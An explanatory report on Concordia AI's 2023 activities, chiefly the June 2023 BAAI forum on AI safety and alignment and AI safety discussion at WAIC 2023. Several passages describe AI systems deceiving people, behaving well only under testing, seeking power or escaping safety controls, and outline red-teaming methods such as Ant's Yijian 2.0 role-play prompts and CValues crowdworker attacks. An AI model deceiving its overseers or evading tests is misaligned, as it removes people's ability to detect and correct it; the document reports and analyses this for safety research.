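# Concordia AI's AI Safety and Alignment forum of 2023 and the World AI Conference in Shanghai

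## Did Concordia AI hold a safety and alignment forum at WAIC in July 2023?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a large state-backed event that Shanghai hosts every year; the 2023 edition ran from 6 to 8 July. In its published accounts of 2023, Concordia mentions no forum of its own at WAIC. It did co-host a full-day forum called "AI Safety and Alignment" (AI安全与对齐) in Beijing on 10 June 2023, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia's English-language newsletter, describes that forum. The earliest WAIC forum that Concordia presents as its own is the "Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum" of 5 July 2024 (Concordia AI, 2024).

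The evidence for the June forum in Beijing is stronger than the evidence against a July forum in Shanghai. Concordia explicitly wrote that the Beijing forum took place, while the case against a Shanghai forum rests on Concordia not mentioning one in documents where a mention would be expected. Some of those omissions are stronger evidence than others.

### Concordia and the two conferences

Brian Tse founded Concordia and is its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving to AI safety, according to his speaker biography for SCAI, a Singapore AI conference (*Brian TSE*, 2023). The organisation advises on Chinese AI safety and governance, supports technical safety research in China, and promotes international cooperation. It has done this by hosting forums, organising lectures, advising on policy, and writing English-language reports and newsletters about what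 Chinese researchers and officials are doing.

Most of what an English reader can learn about Concordia's events therefore comes from Concordia, which organises them. Concordia is also an advocate. Its staff told a Carnegie Council podcast that their first big report on China felt especially urgent because British policymakers were then debating whether to involve China in the first Global AI Safety Summit, and that Concordia saw the summit as a chance to bring the major powers together. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia staff members Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose that the organisation has received consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They add that none of this work had to do with the report, and that Concordia is independent of governments and political groups and takes no funding from them. The undated event page *AI Governance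 in Singapore* lists Tse as an "AI Governance Advisor" to WAIC.

Concordia wants foreigners to take Chinese AI safety seriously and has links to WAIC, so it gains by publicising a forum there and gains nothing by hiding one. This makes its praise for its own events less reliable. But it also means that if Concordia's publications don't mention an event, that is somewhat stronger evidence that it didn't happen than the same omission by an organisation with no stake.

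Concordia AI has ranked WAIC and the BAAI conference as China's top two AI conferences, and its *Special Edition* (2025) calls WAIC the country's flagship AI event. A single research laboratory runs the BAAI conference. WAIC has eight official organisers, including the state planning agency, the ministries for industry and for science, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai government, according to *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍*, a Chinese-language introduction to the 2023 edition.

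At both conferences, a "forum" is a themed session, often with its own host and programme. At a press briefing on 29 June 2023, the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) announced plans for ten themed forums at WAIC, plus an unspecified number of "ecosystem" forums run by companies and industry groups. The branch site in Zhangjiang, a technology district of Shanghai, was to host one core forum, two themed forums and twenty ecosystem forums alone, most of them presumably on the site's two topics, the metaverse and software developers. With so many sessions, a small one could easily have no English-language record.

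### Why the titles are hard to compare

Searching for the title, the usual way to check whether a forum took place, works badly here because one of the key words has no stable English translation.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, which English-speaking specialists treat as separate subjects. Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves against attack or compromise. Security includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its data and the buildings where developers work. A session on preventing thieves from copying a model and a session on whether people could lose control of a machine more intelligent than they are might both have 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) in their titles. Some topics belong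 to both fields, such as robustness to adversarial attack, which is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

English translators differ on whether to use "AI safety" or "AI security" for the same Chinese term. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn covered a dialogue at the June 2023 forum on the day it took place. In English translation, its article *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) gives the subject as "AI security and alignment" and the venue as the "Beijing Zhijing Conference", a garbling of Zhiyuan (智源), the Chinese name of BAAI. An English search for "AI safety" and "BAAI" would miss this article, which is useful outside confirmation that a session on this theme took place in Beijing on 10 June.

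Concordia's own translations have the same problem. In autumn 2023, a Chinese industry association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, set up a committee called 安全治理委员会. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* translates the name as "safety/security governance committee". Zhou, Ng and Tse use "Safety and Security Governance Committee" in the body of their 2024 report, but "AI Safety Governance Committee" in the pages about Concordia.

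Zhou, Ng and Tse examined the *anquan* projects and committees that Chinese industry associations had set up and found that most dealt with content and data security, which an English reader might not expect from the word "safety". So a WAIC programme with *anquan* in several session titles would be weak evidence that anyone there discussed alignment.

Alignment (对齐), the easier term to define, means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. When Zhou, Ng and Tse sorted Chinese research papers by subject, they used a slightly wider definition that also includes controlling what a system tends to do and trying to make its actions good for society.

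The title of Concordia's 2024 WAIC forum used the term "frontier AI", which refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Concordia also includes narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. In spring 2024, its general-purpose examples were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long since overtaken. It excluded GPT-3 as not capable enough, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which play Go and predict protein shapes, as low-risk narrow systems. A forum on frontier AI safety can therefore cover almost all the same topics as one on AI safety and alignment.

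### What Concordia wrote about 2023

The first issue of the newsletter is the closest in time to WAIC. Concordia must have finished it after 15 August 2023, because it discusses a model AI law that a group of Chinese legal scholars published that day. Later issues were to cover about two weeks each, but this one covers three months to give new readers context. WAIC falls in the middle of that period. The issue has items on a 26 May speech by Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, new rules for generative AI from 13 July, and a research paper from 19 July. The last section, on Concordia's own recent work, includes only one event, the June forum at the BAAI conference, with a paragraph on the hosts and speakers and four highlights.

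A second Concordia forum in early July, at a conference of at least equal standing, would have belonged in that section, so its absence is good evidence against a sizeable forum. However, the issue does not cover WAIC at all, although the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023) reported on 8 July that several forums there dealt with the regulation and risks of AI. The editors evidently did not think the 2023 conference needed an item, and they might have felt the same about a minor session in which Concordia took part.

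Two months later, on 23 October 2023, Concordia published its first long report on AI safety in China. Probably the most telling omission is that its summary doesn't include WAIC among the places where Chinese experts discussed the risks of frontier AI in depth in 2023. According to Concordia, more academics took up the subject after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, but it was still not common enough to get dedicated discussion at WAIC or the BAAI conference. For 2023, when the subject had become common, Concordia names two gatherings with in-depth discussions, the BAAI conference and the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology meeting in Beijing's start-up district where Robin Li had given his speech.

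The writers had just named WAIC as a place where such discussion used to be lacking. If Concordia had run a forum on safety and alignment there that July, it would have been the obvious example of the change they were describing, and one that reflected well on Concordia. It is hard to see why they would have left it out. But a summary need not include every example, and CGTN's report shows that people at WAIC did discuss AI risk in some form that year.

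The 2024 report by Zhou, Ng and Tse lists six of Concordia's achievements, none of which is a WAIC forum. Concordia attended the summit at Bletchley Park, launched the newsletter, won a post as deputy chief expert on the industry alliance's committee, co-wrote a report on the open release of large models, organised a fellowship programme on safety and alignment, and co-hosted the full-day forum at the BAAI conference in June 2023.

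This list is weaker evidence than it seems, because it omits two events that certainly took place in the second half of 2023. On 29 October, Tse moderated a sub-forum on AI-generated content at a meeting of the Boao Forum for Asia, an organisation that convenes political and business leaders, and Concordia released a Chinese-language report there on the risks of large models. On 9 December, Concordia moderated and chaired a sub-forum on frontier AI safety and governance at a conference of Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and it devoted a newsletter post to the event. A third omission would not be surprising. The list is a selection of highlights and refers readers to Concordia's 2023 Annual Review for more.

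Later documents add little evidence. The headline topics of *AI Safety in China #2* include the moral reasoning of large models and watermarks for AI-generated content, but no WAIC event. Concordia mentions no earlier WAIC forum in its account of the July 2024 forum, which is consistent with there having been none, but it also does not call the 2024 forum its first.

### What could still be missing

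Concordia almost certainly did not hold a full-day forum at WAIC like the one in June, which had speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. It mentioned no such event in a newsletter six weeks after the conference, in the summary of its October report or in its list of achievements, and it is very unlikely to have left one out of all three.

Concordia could, however, have held a panel of an hour or two with a partner listed in the programme as the host. Even in June, it was only a co-host. Its staff might also have spoken at someone else's forum, which people could later misremember as a Concordia event.

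These accounts are also all in English and aimed at foreign readers. Concordia says that its newsletter had a little over 700 subscribers by May 2024, from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media. The newsletter did not yet exist in July 2023, so Concordia had no English outlet in which to announce or write up a small session, as it later did for its December sub-forum. It has an account on the messaging service WeChat for Chinese readers, and would more naturally have publicized a modest event for a local audience there.

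Concordia hosted a forum on safety and alignment in Beijing in the summer of 2023, and a WAIC forum in the first week of July 2024. Someone working from memory could confuse the two and believe there was a WAIC forum in July 2023 even if there wasn't one.

If a smaller session took place, there should be a record of it in the 2023 Annual Review, Concordia's WeChat posts from that July, or the WAIC programme. Searching the programme's hosts and partners for the organisation's Chinese name, 安远AI, would work better than searching for a particular title, because Concordia has changed the title of its WAIC forum every year since 2024. It was the "AI Safety and Governance Forum" in 2025 and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum" in 2026.

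## What happened at the AI Safety and Alignment forum in Beijing in June 2023?

The forum took up all of Saturday 10 June 2023, the second day of the BAAI conference. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened it by video link, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, closed it. In between, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, talked with Andrew Yao (姚期智) of Tsinghua University. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), the dean of BAAI, discussed whether people can control a superior intelligence. Russell, Huang and Hinton all saw a real danger that people can't. Yao worried more about the people who would own the machines, and Altman asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe.

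### The conference and the programme

The BAAI conference is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of China watches at Lunar New Year. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in 2023, some online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. China Policy dates the conference to 9–11 June, but Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* gives the closing date as 10 June, which fits the advance publicity.

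The event was semi-official. BAAI has the support of the science ministry and the Beijing government, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), and a vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, gave a keynote at the opening on 9 June. According to a Chinese newspaper's report, translated in CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, Wu talked mainly about the economy. He said ChatGPT would start a new industrial revolution and change how people and machines divide up work. He expected new forms of AI, including "superintelligence", to become both more valuable and more disruptive, and he ended by calling for international cooperation. The newspaper did not quote him saying anything about losing control of AI.

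The fullest outline of the safety forum is *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview that the stock-trading platform Longport carried the afternoon before. It lists Altman as speaking and taking questions from 9 am, and Hinton as starting the closing speech at 4:40 pm. The planned topics included safety research on Chinese language models, the alignment of large language models in general (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from huge amounts of text), and ways to make such models pursue the "correct" goals. The organisers also planned to launch the Chinese edition of *The Alignment Problem*, by the American writer Brian Christian.

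Longport's preview also lists Christian; Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China; Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of BAAI; and "Xie Minxi", founder of "Anyuan AI", which is the Mandarin name of Concordia's Brian Tse. The preview was published before the forum, so it doesn't prove that all of them appeared. Concordia AI wrote afterwards that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI gave speeches, but it named only five people. Olah was therefore probably Anthropic's speaker. DeepMind's speaker has not been identified.

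Two other famous guests, Yann LeCun and Max Tegmark, spoke at the plenary session the day before rather than at the forum, as a rough transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) shows.

| Speaker | Session | Video or in person |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Forum, opening speech and questions | Video |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Forum, dialogue | Unclear |
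| Huang Tiejun, BAAI | Forum | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | Forum, closing speech | Unclear |
| Olah, Christian, Zhang Bo, Zhang Hongjiang, Tse | On the forum's advance programme | Unclear |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | Plenary, 9 June | Video |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | Plenary, 9 June | In person |

### Altman's case for working with China

Altman was confident that developers would solve AI's current problems, so he focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He predicted that such systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every field within ten years and could eventually produce more than the largest companies. The resulting wealth could raise everyone's standard of living, he said, but only if countries managed the risks together. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations nuclear watchdog,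 as a precedent, according to *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

He wanted two things from governments. They should agree on standards that apply equally in every country, through a process open to all of them, and they should find ways to verify that others are developing powerful systems safely. Altman admitted that this was ambitious, so he suggested that scientists go first, by sharing technical advances in safety while respecting intellectual property. (Synced has him calling for "API governance" and "API safety", almost certainly a mishearing of AGI.)

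He argued for including China partly because aligning advanced systems is so difficult that it needs the best researchers in the world, and some of them are Chinese. In the question session he added that people in different countries have different values and want different things from an AI system, so developers need advice from many places to make one that serves its users well. He also described OpenAI's alignment work, including "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

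The talent argument is the stronger of the two, since a safety technique that works in Beijing should also work in San Francisco. But OpenAI would have had to do little under the part of the plan that could start at once. Scientists would share what they knew about safety, companies would keep their intellectual property, and nobody would have to slow down. Altman also said that OpenAI would release more of its models openly, but Bloomberg reported that he named no model and gave no date. Weeks earlier, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's proposed AI law passed, which is hard to reconcile with a call for common international rules.

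### Russell and Yao on whose goals machines serve

Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, thought people needed to solve their own problems before considering how to control AI. According to Wallstreetcn, he asked how to stop people from building powerful machines that serve their personal goals at others' expense. He said nobody should assume that machines are fair. They may try to change how people behave, he said, or more precisely, their owners may, with the intention hidden inside a complicated program.

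This is a problem for the usual definition of alignment, which is that a system does what people intend. A perfectly aligned system could still help its owner manipulate everyone else. In Concordia's summary, the dialogue was about making AI decisions reflect everyone's interests, which is much harder than making a machine obey.

Russell was more concerned that nobody understands the machines. He said aeronautical engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but developers of large language models don't know what properties their systems have, let alone how those properties arise from what goes on inside. He saw these models as one piece of a puzzle whose final picture nobody knows, not as AGI. He thought ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, did not understand the world or really answer questions.

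That did not reassure him. Technology companies had said that they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks, and this competition worried him most. He thought people could lose control of their future to AI, just as gorillas lost control of theirs to people. According to Synced's summary of his views at the conference, companies should rethink their plans and governments should regulate.

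Yao and Russell seem to have disagreed about timing, though Wallstreetcn's account is too short to show whether they argued about it. Yao spoke of a window before AGI exists and "before the arms race begins", in which countries could agree on how to govern AI. Russell described companies as already racing. If he was right, an agreement between governments would have to restrain firms that were already competing, which is harder than agreeing not to start. Altman, the head of the most prominent of those firms, had spoken at the same forum, but none of the accounts records an exchange between him and Russell.

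In October 2023, Yao and Russell went on to convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England, with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor who had also appeared at the BAAI conference. The scientists there jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

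### Huang and Hinton on controlling a superior intelligence

Concordia's one-sentence summary of Huang's argument is that controlling something more intelligent than people is difficult, and that researchers know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. He had held some version of this view for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Substack essay, traces it to a 2015 article in which Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain". He was hopeful about it then, but said it might turn out to be a devil. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI. Logogram's author finds the paper muddled. It proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then calls the idea extremely difficult a paragraph later.

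Huang also signed the open letter of spring 2023 that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield. His concern looks sincere, given how early he voiced it, but it has had little visible effect on the work of his institution, BAAI, which has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Bo, who was on the programme, had already questioned an assumption that Huang and Hinton share. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people used to expect to lose control of robots only once robots were about as intelligent as humans. He argued that people had already lost control of neural networks that were still rudimentary.

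Hinton gave the most technical of the talks on record, "Two Paths to Intelligence". On the ordinary, digital path, software is separate from hardware, so any suitable computer can run a network's weights and what the network has learned outlasts any one machine. On the other path, which Hinton called "mortal computation", a network learns to use the analogue quirks of one particular device, without anyone knowing exactly what those quirks are. It could run on far less energy, but its weights would be useless in any other device, so its knowledge would die with the hardware. It would also need a new way to learn, because backpropagation, the standard training method, requires an exact description of the computation. Hinton's candidate, the "Forward-Forward" algorithm, had worked on small standard sets of images.

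He had started this research to save energy, but Synced reports that it led him to believe artificial networks may soon be more intelligent than brains. Synced doesn't explain how. The likely reason is that thousands of identical digital models can each learn something different and then pool the results exactly, whereas people have to explain things to one another.

Hinton was most frightened by deception, because a system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to do anything, without needing a body or access to weapons. He saw one small advantage for humanity. AI systems are built by people and did not evolve, so they may lack the aggressive, competitive goals of apes and humans. But he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent.

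That last argument, like Russell's gorilla comparison, relies on animals that evolved to compete, so Hinton's own point about evolution weakens it. It still puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects control to be easy. Hinton stressed how soon superintelligence might come, while Russell stressed how much was still missing from current models. But Russell didn't give a late date for superintelligence, and a missing piece could be found quickly.

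### What LeCun and Tegmark said the day before

The sharpest disagreement of the conference came at the plenary on 9 June. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that large language models were a dead end because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. The calculation also makes the strong assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake.

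LeCun proposed machines that predict the results of possible actions and choose the plan with the lowest "cost". Designers would build safety rules into the cost, and the machine would have to satisfy them every time it acted. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI scientist, asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as specified. LeCun replied that the module would need careful engineering, but that one mistake would not let AI escape and take over. He compared asking whether superintelligence can be safe to asking an engineer in 1930 about the safety of turbojets, which did not exist yet.

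Engineers made turbojets reliable over decades by learning from failures. The comparison helps only if people can survive and correct the first serious failure of a superintelligent machine, and Hinton, Russell and Tegmark doubted that they could.

Tegmark, a physicist who had initiated the letter asking for a pause, spoke next. He pointed out that people pursuing their own goals had driven less intelligent species to extinction, and he called the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race" that nobody can win. As Yao would the next day, he separated the problem of making a machine obey its owner from the problem of giving owners good incentives. He said the pause would mainly affect a few Western companies.

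Tegmark's technical hope was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks function. In response to LeCun's claim that language models know nothing of the world, he described a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had built an internal representation of the board. Tegmark eventually wanted to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in a form that people can prove safe. A superintelligent system could write the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a short program that people fully understand could do the checking. But most of his examples were small, such as networks that add numbers on a clock face, and someone would still have to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof.

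### How the press covered the forum

Most of the coverage was about Altman and US-China rivalry. Bloomberg led with his request for Chinese help on safety. The Wall Street Journal described the conference as one of China's most prominent meeting places for Chinese and Western researchers, according to a summary in ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. About a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part, as did speakers from Huawei and iFlytek, two Chinese companies under American sanctions. ETCentric also noted that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

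Global Times used the event to criticise American efforts at "decoupling" from Chinese technology. It quoted a Beijing researcher, Wang Peng, who thought geopolitical tension would make international rules hard to agree on, though some cooperation might be possible. It also wrote that Tegmark "told the forum on Friday", using "forum" for the whole conference. Readers could easily conclude that he spoke at the safety forum, which took place on Saturday.

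Bloomberg and Global Times both name BAAI as the host and do not mention Concordia. The claim that Concordia co-hosted and moderated the forum comes from Concordia itself. Longport's preview gives it some support by listing Concordia's founder among the participants.

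## How was AI safety discussed at WAIC in July 2023, and elsewhere in China that summer?

WAIC 2023 had several sessions on AI safety, most of them about whether people could trust the output of large models. Speakers worried about invented facts, leaked personal data, bias and illegal content. Elon Musk warned at the opening ceremony about machines more capable than people, but press reports of the conference contain little else about losing control of AI. Elsewhere that summer, the head of Baidu, a government adviser and China's ambassador to the United Nations all raised that risk in public.

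### The sessions on safety and ethics

WAIC was mainly an industry fair. According to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023), the organisers expected more than 400 exhibitors and 30 large models, and the opening speakers talked about language models, robots, self-driving cars and industrial uses of AI. But "rule of law and security" was one of the ten main topics, and the Shanghai Municipal Government had promised forums on AI governance, the ethics of science and technology, and trustworthy AI.

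On 6 July, Zhang Jianwei, spokesman of the Crossmodal Learning research project, gave a plenary talk titled "Prospects of Global General Artificial Intelligence Technology and Challenges of Safety and Ethics". The title would also have suited the June forum in Beijing. The project's notice, *Prof. Dr. Jianwei Zhang at World AI Conference* (2023), gives the title in English and Chinese but does not describe what Zhang said. The Chinese title uses the ambiguous word *anquan*, so it does not show whether the talk was about loss of control.

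Tongji University in Shanghai released ethical guidelines and a risk assessment for models like ChatGPT at its own WAIC forum. It also published a white paper with Baidu on legal responsibility for self-driving cars. SHINE's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023) reports that Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO warned the forum by video that biased data can lead AI systems to reproduce discrimination. The organisers wanted to address the "ethical, legal and governance risks" of intelligent technology, according to Tongji University's *2023 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Successfully held* (2023).

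The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, started a "collaborative community" for large models. More than a dozen companies joined, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD. Most of the community's planned work was commercial or academic, such as an open service platform and exchanges between companies and universities. SHINE's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023) also lists reducing "potential governance risks" among the community's tasks.

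The forum on trustworthy AI on 7 July probably had the most technical content on safety. He Jifeng, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that trustworthy AI needs secure data, accountability for what systems do, explainable algorithms, a trustworthy network environment, and respect for law and ethics. People would want all of this from a superintelligent machine too, but a system could have explainable algorithms and a legally accountable owner and still resist being switched off.

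### How Yijian 2.0 tests a model

At the same forum, the financial technology company Ant Group and Tsinghua University released Yijian 2.0 (蚁鉴2.0), a platform for testing the safety of AI models. Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023) describes how the platform uses one generative model to look for weaknesses in another.

A developer connects a model to the Yijian platform through a programming interface, without writing test code. Yijian's own model then generates a huge number of test prompts that imitate the tricks of online criminals to draw bad answers from the developer's model. The platform checks the answers for hundreds of risks and produces a report, which the developer can use to fix the model. Li Junkui, a technical head in Ant's security division, compared the platform to a hacker who never sleeps, and expected the tester and the tested model to improve each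 other, like an examiner and an athlete.

The risks fall into three classes: data security, content security and ethics. Huanqiu's examples are personal privacy, ideology, crime, and bias and discrimination. A tester might ask a model to play a private detective and then request somebody's home address. Because ideology is included, a model can fail for saying something politically unacceptable, which is unrelated to whether people can control it.

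Yijian also has a tool that grades the explanations AI systems give for their decisions. It uses more than 20 indicators to assess seven qualities, including completeness, accuracy and stability. Ant made this tool free to developers, along with the test for generated content and a test of robustness.

Automatic testing is useful because people can't write enough prompts by hand to cover everything users will try. But it depends on judging the answers reliably, and Huanqiu doesn't report how Yijian identifies harmful answers or how often it is wrong. There was also no agreed standard to compare it with. Eleven days later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that nobody had standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse and safety, according to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

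The method could be extended to catastrophic misuse fairly easily. A model that generates trick questions about stolen identities could also generate them about pathogens or attacks on power grids, although experts would have to judge the answers. Loss of control is much harder to test this way, because a dangerous system might behave well during testing, or do harm only over a long series of actions that each look innocent. Huanqiu mentions no tests for deception, self-copying or attempts to gain power, but by spring 2024 a Tianjin University group had a benchmark that included power-seeking and "self-awareness", according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

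Like Ant, the AI company SenseTime (2023) saw a market here, and on 18 July it announced a "trustworthy AI toolbox" called SenseTrust, which also evaluates models for ethics and security. Chinese rules on generative AI issued five days earlier required security assessments, so companies had a commercial reason to want tools that find forbidden content before the regulator does.

### How far WAIC discussed loss of control

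Musk gave the clearest warning, in a video speech mostly about robots and self-driving cars. He said that machines would do a growing share of the thinking on Earth. According to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023), he also said that a "superintelligence" running on huge numbers of advanced computers would be more capable than people and carried risks, so it needed oversight.

LeCun repeated his Beijing proposal to build safety into an AI system's goals. Some goals would stop it from deceiving or dominating people, and designers would have to be careful with any goals that made it curious. He rejected strict regulation and thought open source was the only way to make AI safe in the long run. Wenhui Daily also reported that he recommended bigger autoregressive language models as the best route to human-level AI. He had argued the opposite in Beijing, so this is almost certainly a reporting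 error.

The Chinese scientists on the Beijing programme talked about other subjects in Shanghai. Andrew Yao, who had discussed an AI arms race with Stuart Russell four weeks earlier, spoke about robots that had several senses and could teach themselves new skills. Zhang Bo complained that ChatGPT got the words of Tsinghua's school song wrong, even after he corrected it. He wanted China to develop AI that was "safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable", and stressed that its results must be correct. He had used "loss of control" just as broadly in his 2022 remark about neural networks.

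Other speakers used "controllable" in the same way. Chen Bing wrote in Xinmin Weekly that experts at the conference had called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI (*当AI沾染人类恶习之后……*, 2023). Chen's examples were a chatbot that treated the writer Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren (his real name) as two people, another that invented eight academic experts, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be racist within a day.

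Even a forum on 7 July with "risks" of general AI in its title seems to have been largely about hardware. According to the press report, Dai Qionghai of Tsinghua spoke about the shortage of computing power and AI's electricity use, which might reach 5% of the world's supply by 2030. Wenhui Daily reported talk of energy, the design of models and chips, and film-making at a plenary on how general AI would affect society.

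Loss of control was not a main theme of WAIC, though someone may well have discussed it at length in a smaller session, since newspapers covered only a few of the many sessions. Yao clearly took the danger seriously, which suggests that the choice of topics mattered more than the choice of speakers. In 2024, Wenhui Daily wrote that WAIC discussed AI governance every year but had never before given it so much prominence.

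### Warnings from Baidu and at the United Nations

Robin Li's speech of 26 May was mostly about the benefits of large models, but he also said that people must avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public mention of this risk by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li wanted countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules. His reasons were partly competitive, as he said that a country has to be at the card table to influence those rules.

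Huang Tiejun had signed the pause letter, and in May another senior Chinese researcher, Zeng Yi, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and advises the science ministry on AI governance. In June he called for global regulation in a newspaper essay, which his institute published as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023).

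Zeng and the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, both spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July. Zeng, giving what he called his personal view, said that generative AI has no real understanding and so isn't truly intelligent. He said that even near-term AI could cause human extinction, since it might exploit human weaknesses without knowing what life and death are. On the longer term, he said that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people, and that finding one may take decades. He proposed a Security Council working group on near-term and long-term risks, and wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

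Zeng's near-term argument is the weaker one because he did not explain how a system without understanding would get enough power to kill everyone. The argument is more plausible if people let such systems make important decisions, especially in the military, which he told the Council not to do.

Zhang Jun, speaking for the government, wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and warned against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse", according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). He also called the misuse of AI by terrorists a significant threat to peace. Concordia took the speech as a sign that the government was aware of extreme risks. That is reasonable, but Zhang mentioned risks beyond human control in the same sentence as killing by autonomous machines, so he may have been thinking partly of weapons. He also said that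 each country should govern AI according to its own conditions, and accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing the technological progress of others.

Binding rules were better evidence of the government's priorities. The internet regulator issued its interim measures on generative AI on 13 July, three months after the first draft and five days before Zhang's speech. The measures do not address loss of control. After complaints from industry, officials had dropped a requirement that training data and generated content be "truthful and accurate", and another that companies retrain a model within three months of a report that it had produced banned content. Officials also seem to have exempted research that is not open to the public. The state planning agency and the science ministry signed the measures, though they had not signed the two previous major AI regulations, and Concordia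 saw this as a sign of more interest in development.

Independent scholars went further in their model AI law of 15 August. Developers of the riskiest systems would need a government permit, which would require them to employ staff who understood human supervision. Providers would have to ensure that a person could take over at any time. But the model law was only a proposal, and much of it was about promoting innovation.

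### Early alignment research

Chinese researchers also published on alignment that summer, though much of their work was closer to Yijian's tests than to Zeng's warning. *CValues* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by Alibaba researchers, tested in Chinese how well ten language models followed human values. It distinguished "safety", meaning that an answer contains nothing harmful, from "responsibility", meaning that it also gives people positive guidance. If asked whether children of divorced parents are more likely to become depressed, a model could give a safe answer by saying yes and recommending counselling. A responsible answer would also explain how divorced parents can support a child.

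The team paid crowdworkers to trick an early chatbot into giving unsafe answers and kept 1,300 of the prompts that worked. Eight experts each wrote another 100 prompts to test responsibility. Three annotators then judged each model's answers to the safety prompts. In a separate multiple-choice test, the models only had to choose the safer of two answers.

| Model | Answers that annotators judged safe | Safer option chosen in multiple choice |
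|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| MOSS | 88.9% | 38.1% |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 | 77.8% | 89.3% |

Ziya was good at recognising a safe answer but worse at giving one, because it was so helpful that it made suggestions even for illegal requests. MOSS had the opposite problem and did worse than chance on multiple choice. A developer who used only one of the tests would have misjudged either model. The evidence on responsibility is thinner, since the experts scored only Alibaba's own ChatPLUG-13B. That model averaged 6.5 out of 10, but only 2.2 in social science, where the expert gave a 1 whenever she found any fault.

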